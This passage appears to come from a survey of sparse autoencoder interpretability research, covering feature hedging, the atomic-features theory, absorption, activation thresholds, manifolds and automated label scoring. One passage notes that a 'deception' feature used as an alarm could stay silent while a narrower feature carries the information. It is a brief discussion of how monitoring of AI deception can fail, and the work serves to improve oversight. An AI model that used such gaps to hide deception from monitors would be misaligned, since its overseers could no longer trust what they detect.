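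Chanin and colleagues trained one-feature autoencoders on artificial data and found this kind of blending. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent the blending in the jazz case, because the blended feature is active on exactly the same texts as the pure one.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in real models. They added 64 features to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old features' directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. If the old features had not been mixed with others, their directions should not have moved. In Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 features, with much more at 4,096 and below.

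Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a specialized feature activates instead of a general one on some inputs. Matryoshka training has the opposite effect because its small inner dictionaries hedge more. On this evidence, no dictionary size gives pure features.

### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, October 2026) argues that a single correct list of features could exist despite this variation. It assumes that the linear representation hypothesis, *f*(*x*) = *A z*(*x*), holds exactly, with the network having *M* basic directions, called atoms, and each input activating at most *K* of them.

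They also assume that the atoms do not overlap too much. For any list *v* of positive or negative strengths with at most 2*K* nonzero entries, the length of *Av* must be at least a fixed positive fraction of the length of *v*. Each activation then has only one description with at most *K* atoms. If two such descriptions produced the same activation, their difference *v* would have at most 2*K* nonzero entries and *Av* would be zero, so *v* would have to be zero and the descriptions would be the same. The four-feature dictionary in the film example violates this assumption, since "sentiment" plus "film" gave the same activation as the two blends.

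Peng and colleagues then prove a uniqueness theorem, which they checked with the proof checker Lean. Suppose a rival dictionary obeys the same overlap rule and also reproduces every activation exactly. If the inputs are varied enough, three things follow:

- The rival cannot make do with fewer than *K* features per input.
- If it has fewer than *M* features in total, it must allow at least 2*K* features per input.
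- If it has the same *M* and *K*, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

The proof of the second result links each atom to the rival features needed to rebuild it. If rebuilding an atom always took fewer than 2*K* rival features, every group of atoms would be linked to at least as many rival features as there are atoms in the group. Hall's theorem, a standard result on matching, would then match each atom to a different rival feature, so the rival could not be smaller.

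"Varied enough" is a demanding condition because the strengths of every set of *K* atoms must vary freely rather than keep to a few fixed relationships. In the coloured shapes example, if blue and square always have strength 1, the "blue square" feature reproduces them exactly and the theorem does not apply. If the two strengths vary separately, "blue square" cannot reproduce a faint blue with a strong square. The theorem therefore rules out combined features for concepts that vary in degree, but not for concepts that are either on or off.

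Real dictionaries are also too small and only approximate, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let *p* be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the *m* most common. A well-trained dictionary of *m* features finds every atom for which

*p* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*. If *C* were 5 and the remaining atoms' shares added up to 0.02, for example, the dictionary would find every atom active on at least 10% of inputs. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and more atoms qualify.

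Peng and colleagues use an example to show why separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better than a combined word if trees sometimes appear without sidewalks. They imagine a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and wants a small vocabulary. The single word "sidewalktree" would save space, but to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary would then be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a lone tree would take two words instead of one.

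The formal result also requires that, in any pair of atoms, each appears often enough without the other. The dictionary must allow the right number of active features, *K*, and come close to the lowest possible error. A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a child atom such as "jazz" is active only when its parent "music" is. It guarantees that features are active on nearly the right inputs, but not that their directions are exact.

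The recovery principle gives a reason to expect some agreement, but it does not predict how much. In the proof, *C* grows extremely fast with the number of active features. With 32 active, it has around 3,000 digits, so no atom in a real dictionary would meet the condition. Peng and colleagues say the bound is probably far from tight, and their simulations recovered many more atoms than it guarantees.

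### Three predictions and their results

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions: many features in small dictionaries should persist in all larger ones, dictionaries trained on different data should share features, and large enough dictionaries should find both parents and children. They tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million of these vectors, and raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

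To test the first prediction, the researchers looked for features with a match in every larger dictionary. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of directions had such a match for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nvidia model. Comparing when features were active, instead of their directions, gave 60% and 66%. The researchers also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with a different seed.

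| Features in the Gemini dictionary | Matched in a run with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The drop at 32,768 features is notable because persisting should have been easier than at 4,096. Features in the 32,768-feature dictionary had to match those in only two larger dictionaries, compared with five for the 4,096-feature dictionary. The theory can explain the drop if larger dictionaries add rarer features, which training recovers less reliably. Common features were more likely to persist, which fits this explanation.

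For the second prediction, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across pairs of collections. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, at most 15% of the components matched, with a median of 1%. This suggests that the dictionaries' agreement is not just due to similar data. But principal components are a weak baseline, since a small change in the data can rotate them. One of the five collections also contained all the others, so some pairs shared text.

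The third prediction concerned known hierarchies: the first letters of words, cities within countries and continents, and species within larger groups. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the feature that identified it best and tested that feature on new examples. Average accuracy at every level was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features, so larger dictionaries did not lose the general categories.

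In some cases, a general feature disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. With 512 features, the best Gemini feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, this fell to 24%, because a separate "ab" feature was active on most of those words instead. With 131,072 features, it rose again to 95%. The usual account of splitting doesn't explain why the general feature would return. However, the dip disappeared when smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones. Much of the splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features, rather than from the size of the dictionary.

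### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by treating some learned features as "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. In their example, the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and the features the dictionary learns depend on how many are available to represent them.

| Features available | What they represent | Is one feature active on all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pet" mixed with some "cat" and some "dog" | Yes |
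| 2 | "Pet" plus "cat"; "pet" plus "dog" | No |
| 3 | "Pet"; "cat"; "dog" | Yes |

A dictionary with one feature learns the same kind of mixture as in hedging. With two features, the general feature has split, and with three, the dictionary can learn the atoms. On this account, a dictionary goes through hedging and then splitting as it grows, provided that enough features can be active at once.

The model could also explain why some features have several meanings. In the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary, one feature responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction as a sum of 17 directions from the largest dictionary, including separate ones for these topics. But this treats the largest dictionary's features as indivisible, and a still larger dictionary might break them down too. The decomposition therefore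 illustrates the theory but doesn't test it independently.

### How much of the disagreement the theory explains

The theory fits the evidence on rare and common features well. Song and colleagues found that common features agree most between runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features are active less often. The theory also suggests a new explanation for Leask and colleagues' results. Their dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 features, but the average number active at once rose only from 35 to 44. If the larger dictionaries needed more active features than this, the theory predicts that they would learn combinations such as "Einstein".

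Increasing the number of active features does not reliably improve agreement, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80 in GPT-2 dictionaries of fixed size, the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12% and the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with more active features. In the atomic experiments themselves, raising the number from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary lowered the share of features that persisted from 73% to 59%. This is consistent with the theory if 128 exceeds the right number for a dictionary of that size, but no one knows the right number in advance, which makes the theory hard to refute.

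The leftover instability is also unexplained. Unstable features remained in GPT-2 after 10 billion tokens of training, and the artificial data that reproduced their behaviour placed 20 directions in a single plane. The atomic theory assumes that this arrangement does not occur. If real networks contain regions like this plane, different dictionaries may find the same region even though no particular set of features within it is correct.

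The assumption that activations are exact sums of a few atoms is also doubtful. In the middle layers of language models, larger dictionaries barely reduce part of the reconstruction error, and some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on curves. Peng and colleagues reply that a few atoms whose strengths vary together can trace a curve, and they show small groups of features doing this for dates and colours. This makes curves compatible with the theory but does not explain the persistent error.

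Finally, all of the theory's tests on real models used embedding models. An embedding summarizes a whole text, whereas the dictionaries used to explain language models mostly describe single tokens partway through a computation. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next. The main comparisons of directions in the existing tests used a threshold of 0.7 and the strictest used 0.8, which the blends in the film example would just meet. A stricter threshold in the residual stream tests would help to separate recovered atoms from blends that resemble them.

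## Where a feature begins and ends

Even when two dictionaries agree on a feature, it may be unclear which inputs the feature covers. A label such as "nuclear weapons" suggests that the feature separates texts on that subject from all others. Whether it does depends on how strong an activation counts as "on", whether every text about nuclear weapons activates the feature, and whether a single direction is the right shape for the concept.

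### How strong counts as on

The simplest rule counts a feature as on whenever its strength is above zero, but the dictionary's design determines when that happens. A TopK dictionary keeps only the highest-scoring features at each token, so a feature with the same score can be on at one token and off at another. JumpReLU thresholds are fixed after training, but training doesn't fit them to the label someone later writes.

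Researchers often choose a feature's label by reading its strongest activations, and the label tends to fit the weaker ones less well. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples. One feature activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, but more weakly on text about international conflict in general, including a report about troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. Another activated most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle, but also weakly on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same objection to the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The critic estimated by eye from a graph that the label fits only the very strongest activations, fewer than 10% of the total.

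Overlap between directions is one likely reason that features activate weakly on text that doesn't fit their labels. Suppose the encoder detects nuclear weapons along a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for war in general. Ignoring offsets, a text with war at strength 5 and no nuclear weapons gets a score of 1.5, the same as a text with nuclear weapons at strength 1.5 and no war. A score of 5 is much less likely to come from war alone, which would need a strength of nearly 17. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, suggest that the model may also have low confidence or the dictionary may be imperfect. The label could also be too narrow. If a concept comes in degrees, its feature should be weakly active on marginal cases.

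Raising the threshold removes false alarms but misses more tokens that are about the concept. The table shows invented numbers for a "nuclear weapons" feature tested on 10,000 tokens, 100 of which are about nuclear weapons.

| Strength must exceed | Relevant tokens missed | False alarms | Share of counted tokens that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 360 | 20% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 80% |
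| 3 | 70 | 0 | 100% |

The right threshold depends on the purpose. Someone looking for every mention of nuclear weapons would choose a low one, and someone citing an activation as evidence would choose a high one. The last column also depends on the texts. If they had ten times as many relevant tokens, the same feature's share at a threshold of zero would rise from 20% to 71%.

Thresholds affect comparisons between dictionaries too. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) counts a dictionary's interpretable features using only activations above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer features of better quality. At a threshold of 15, a TopK dictionary had more than 3,000 interpretable features and a ReLU dictionary just over 1,000. Some of that gap may arise because the L1 penalty shrinks the ReLU dictionary's activations, leaving fewer above any fixed threshold.

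In the invented example, the feature is inactive on ten relevant tokens, so even a threshold of zero misses them.

### Inactive does not mean absent

Gaps like this can follow a pattern that the label doesn't suggest. *A is for Absorption* tested whether features in Gemma 2 2B track the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. One feature was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". The model could still spell "short", and a linear probe, a formula fitted to labelled activations, could still detect the S from the activation.

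A feature for the word "short" carried the first-letter information in place of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, ablating it had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

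The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the word's activation is (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct it with strengths of 1 and 1. A single "short" feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) does the same with a strength of 1.41, so it needs fewer active features and a smaller sum of strengths. Other texts could correct the blends in the film example, but none can correct this one, because "short" always begins with S.

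An experiment on artificial data with four perpendicular directions confirmed the explanation. The autoencoder recovered all four directions when they were active independently. But when the researchers made one direction active only alongside another, the feature for the other, more general direction became inactive wherever the specific one was active. The data fitted the linear representation hypothesis exactly, so absorption does not require curved or otherwise unusual representations.

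To measure absorption in real models, the researchers looked for words where the probe identified the first letter correctly but every main feature for that letter was inactive. They counted a case only if one other feature pointed partly along the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the spelling than any other feature. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The count is probably too low because it omits cases where several features share the letter or where the main feature is weakly active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure that includes partial absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

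The original measure also fails in Gemma's later layers, where attention has already moved information about the letter to another token, so ablating features on the word itself has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for dictionaries, avoids this problem by measuring how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction instead of ablating the feature.

Allowing more active features reduces absorption, so the letter features miss fewer right words, but they are also active on more wrong ones. In dictionaries with few active features, they were rarely active on wrong words but missed many right ones. This trade-off resembles the one in the table, except that training fixes it before anyone chooses a threshold. No dictionary matched the linear probe.

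Some gaps are harmless, as when one dictionary had separate features for words beginning with a capital L and a lowercase l. Anyone who knows this can use both features together. Absorption is harder to allow for because the exceptions look arbitrary. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent. This matters most for features that might be used as alarms. If a "deception" feature is inactive throughout a conversation, a narrower feature, such as one for lies about money, may be carrying the same information. Such gaps are harder to find for deception than for first letters, which can be checked against a list of English words, because there is no complete list of the forms deception takes.

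### How often features miss similar texts

Absorption is only one cause of gaps. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured gaps from any cause. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use feature labels, so a badly worded label can't make a reliable feature look unreliable.

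They applied it to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity, but some with good labels did not. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

To check whether the new passages were simply poor imitations, the researchers showed human judges passages that had failed to activate a feature, without revealing where they came from. The judges rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. So most of the failures were on passages that people would expect the feature to cover. This doesn't prove that the feature is at fault, though, because the network may respond to a difference that readers don't notice.

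Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Seven dictionary designs showed the same trend, including Matryoshka, whose nested training should protect general features. Dictionaries with more active features had higher sensitivity, which fits the results on absorption.

These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 passages, and features that often became inactive when the passages were shortened. This removed 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature dictionaries. The new passages also imitated mostly strong examples, so they tested clear cases of each concept more than borderline ones.

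### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some gaps may arise because a single direction can't fully represent the concept. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, and a feature's direction points at Monday. Its dot product is 1 with Monday, 0.62 with both Tuesday and Sunday, and negative with the other days. No threshold can separate Tuesday from Sunday, because locating a day on the circle takes two coordinates and the dot product is only one number.

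*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a model variable needs several dimensions. It calls a variable irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, so a place could reduce to two separate variables. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, since a point at the far right must be halfway up.

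Engels and colleagues searched for such variables by grouping dictionary features with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. They then tested whether larger models use such circles to answer questions like "What day comes two days after Monday?" They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

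That is good evidence that the circle can determine the answer, but a circle alone doesn't show how a model calculates. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is really continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if positions between the days represented times of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day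 changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours.

The space between the days on the circle seems to be mostly empty. In web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" didn't produce activations between the days either. As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. When the researchers moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each day.

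If this is right, a dictionary with one feature per day puts its boundaries where the network has real gaps. A researcher who treated the seven features as unrelated would still miss their order around the circle. The result may not extend to colour or temperature, which vary continuously.

### Cutting a curve into features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies curved shapes of this kind, called manifolds, and describes two ways a dictionary could represent one. It could "capture" the manifold with a small, fixed group of features that are active together everywhere on it, like the two axes of a circle. Or it could "tile" the manifold with many features, each active on only one stretch.

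Bhalla and colleagues trained five dictionary designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found neither in a clean form. The features did tile the manifolds, but with many redundant and overlapping pieces, which they call dilution. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more features than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries had features for the final digit, each active for one year in every ten, alongside features for the decade. The boundaries of such features depend partly on how the dictionary divides the curve. This could also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries, since the same curve can be tiled in many equally good ways.

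Defenders of dictionaries can argue that splitting a curve into several features still describes it accurately, only less simply. The best evidence for this is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. This requires counting the characters on the current line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping ranges. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

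Together, the ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's position within the six dimensions with the position for another count, the model broke the line in a different place, so it does use this part of the activation. They regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, and call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation. The features were also useful in practice, since the researchers had made little progress when they first tried to study the task without them.

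The reply holds here because the group is known, the features together reproduce the curve, and their strengths are kept. The count is near 50 if the two features above are about equally strong, and nearer 45 if the second is only weakly active. That weak activation shows where the count lies on the curve, and discarding it as noise would leave only a range of 35 to 55. A threshold that suits a "nuclear weapons" feature could therefore make the description of a count less precise.

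The reply is weaker when nobody knows which features belong together. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping features with similar directions. But in Bhalla and colleagues' tests on colours, days and temperature, similar directions did not reliably identify the features of one manifold. Grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better, and also revealed an unexpected group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this method unreliable, because some features respond to parts of several manifolds.

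The reply also doesn't support claims about a single feature. The feature for 35 to 55 characters doesn't show that the network treats 55 as a boundary, and strengthening that feature alone may push the activation off the curve instead of along it. For a continuous quantity, only the group of features can be a true or false description of the network, and a label for one feature gives at best a rough position on the curve.

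## Testing what a feature is said to mean

A feature's label is a hypothesis about which texts activate the feature. A text can refute the label by activating the feature without fitting the label, or by fitting the label without activating the feature. Looking for both kinds of text by hand would take too long for a dictionary with thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models write the labels and score them.

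### How language models write and score labels

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of the procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate the feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 test passages, and it predicted which passages activate the feature. Half of the passages activated the feature, at various strengths, and the other half were random text that did not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

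In other versions, the judge makes a different prediction. In "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) relied on this version. In "simulation", which is the oldest version and takes the most compute, the judge predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.

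The choice of test passages matters as much as the judge. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, a judge who always answered "inactive" would be right every time, whatever the label. Testing on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones solves this problem, but the random ones are still too easy to classify because they rarely resemble anything in the label.

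Suppose a feature is active only on the word "wait". The examples that activate it most strongly all come from worked solutions to maths problems, where "wait" usually introduces a correction, so the language model labels the feature "the writer notices a mistake".

| Test passages | Label predicts | Feature is | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 corrections that include "wait" | Active | Active | 45 |
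| 5 passages about waiting for a bus | Inactive | Active | 0 |
| 50 random passages with no corrections and no "wait" | Inactive | Inactive | 50 |

The label scores 95%, but it would score zero on a test with 50 passages about buses and 50 corrections without the word "wait". Reading more of the strongest examples wouldn't reveal the mistake if they all came from the same kind of text.

A low score is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that these methods combine the quality of the label and the interpretability of the feature in one score. A feature with a clear meaning will score badly if the first language model describes it badly.

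### "Reasoning" features

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Several research groups have looked for features that are more active on such text than on ordinary text, and have called them reasoning features. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this label is accurate. To count as a reasoning feature, a feature had to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and stay active when someone reworded the reasoning without changing its logic.

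Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why an L1 penalty can leave little except a shared cue, even if the dictionary contains every relevant direction. Suppose all reasoning texts share one cue direction, such as one for "wait", and otherwise vary along 100 further directions, because the same argument can be phrased in many ways. If the cue has strength 1 and the variation is equally large overall, the strength along each of the 100 directions is typically about 0.1. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.6 shrinks every strength by 0.3 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while in about three texts out of four, none of the other 100 directions keeps any strength. This calculation takes the dictionary as given, and Ma and colleagues present it as a motivation for their experiments rather than a model of real training.

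The researchers ran the experiments in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts. The models included two sizes of Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. One collection contained hard maths problems with worked solutions, and the other contained questions and answers on many subjects. In each configuration, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within each group. The average *d* of the chosen features was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations, so these features distinguished the two kinds of text.

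For the first test, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. For example, they put three such words at the start of the passage or scattered them through it. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active.

The second test covered features that had not clearly responded to inserted words, with at most 20 from each configuration. The language model Gemini 3 Pro used the examples that activated each feature most strongly to propose what pattern the feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". This text counted if the feature reached at least half of its highest activation on the original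 reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning, which counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three valid counterexamples of each kind, and then classified the feature.

The totals below add up the published results for the 14 main configurations. Some features may be counted twice because the researchers tested each dictionary with both collections of reasoning texts.

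| Outcome | Candidates, out of 1,400 |
|---|---|
| Large response to inserted words (*d* of at least 0.8) | 614 |
| Medium response (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 |
| Small response (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 |
| No clear response, then tested with counterexamples | 248 |
| No clear response, not tested further | 116 |

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

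These results are strong evidence against the way researchers had chosen and labelled the features. A feature that is much more active on one collection of text than on another could be tracking any of the many differences between them. The evidence against individual features is more uneven. A quarter of the features that responded to inserted words did so only weakly, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its largest response across several ways of inserting words, which makes a response easier to find. Ten rounds of deliberate searching might also turn up counterexamples to some accurate labels, since even well-labelled features often miss passages that people would expect them to cover. The count of zero would be more informative if it were compared with the failure rate of features whose labels nobody disputes.

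A defender could also argue that inserting words tests the wrong claim. If the network treats "therefore" as a sign of reasoning, a feature that represents this should also be active on text where the word was merely inserted. The experiments refute the label "this text contains reasoning", but not the label "the network treats this text as reasoning". To support the second label, researchers would have to show that the network then processes the altered text as reasoning. In a small steering experiment, strengthening three of the features left test scores unchanged or lower. This doesn't settle the question, because strengthening even a correctly labelled feature can disrupt a model.

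Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activity. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or take a form that a sum of directions does not capture.

### Dictionaries trained on randomised networks

Counterexamples test one label at a time. To find out whether a high average score is evidence of a good dictionary, researchers need to compare it with the score of a dictionary that should do badly.

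Heap and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had the models' initial weights, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In many settings, the automated label scores and reconstruction errors were similar for trained and random networks, although the gap in label scores was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they also gave a trained network a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated. Label scores then fell almost to chance.

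The control suggests that the high scores can come from structure in the input. In a random network, the word "nature" still enters as the same vector and leaves a recognizable trace in later layers. If the input is a sparse sum *x* = *Dz*, multiplying it by any random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same strengths *z* on new directions. A dictionary can therefore find a "nature" feature in a random network, and the label "the word nature" will be accurate. Automated scoring shows whether a feature is predictable from the text, which doesn't require the network to have learned anything.

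Heap and colleagues found one measure that did distinguish trained networks from random ones: how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They stress that dictionaries for trained networks may well capture more than those for random ones, even though the average scores don't show it. Other tests do show a difference. The share of features that reappear in runs with different seeds drops sharply when the network is random, and in networks that play chess, dictionaries extract much more of the board's structure from trained weights than from random ones.

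In trained networks too, an accurately labeled feature may reflect a pattern in the researchers' text that the network never learned to represent. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* imagines a model whose training text excluded Wikipedia. If researchers trained a dictionary on the model's activations for text that included Wikipedia, the dictionary would probably learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation style.

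### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders recover known directions. They built activations from 3,200 such directions and trained four sparse autoencoder designs on them, with settings matched to the data. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. TopK recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version of the test.

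Explained variance can therefore be high even when most of the features are wrong, as in the earlier film example, where two blended features rebuilt the activation exactly. But the result for TopK shows that sparse autoencoders don't always fail at this task. The known directions in the main test were also active independently of one another, which is unrealistic, though Korznikov and colleagues argue that real correlations would make the task harder.

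They repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a public set of artificial data with 16,384 known directions, in which some directions are active together and others form hierarchies. They measured the average similarity between each known direction and the closest learned one. With 20 active features, TopK explained 90% of the variance and reached a similarity of 0.64, while Matryoshka explained 77% and reached 0.31. The four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance and similarity. So explained variance may be a fair way to compare dictionaries, even though it is a poor measure of how well any one of them recovers the known directions.

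### Dictionaries with random parts

No such check is possible on a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with deliberately handicapped ones. They used three designs:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that detect each feature stay random. The decoder still learns which direction each feature should write.
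- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder is free.

On Gemma 2 2B, the handicapped dictionaries came close to trained ones. The paper's summary reports 0.87 against 0.90 for automated label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Probing predicts a known property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from the single most informative feature. The causal editing test, RAVEL, copies some of the feature strengths for one word, such as "Tokyo", into the activation for another, such as "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone.

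The figures in the summary come from different handicapped designs, and no single design matched the trained dictionary on every measure. The next table gives the BatchTopK results at layer 12, with 160 active features.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
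| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from another version of the frozen decoder, whose random directions followed the overall spread of real activations. That version scored 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

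The completely frozen designs also tend to do worst on the tests that depend on their frozen part. Label scores and probing depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so good results on these tests are not surprising. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7, while the trained dictionary's average score was 0.90. Editing also depends on what features add to the activation, which the decoder determines, and the frozen decoder did worst on that test.

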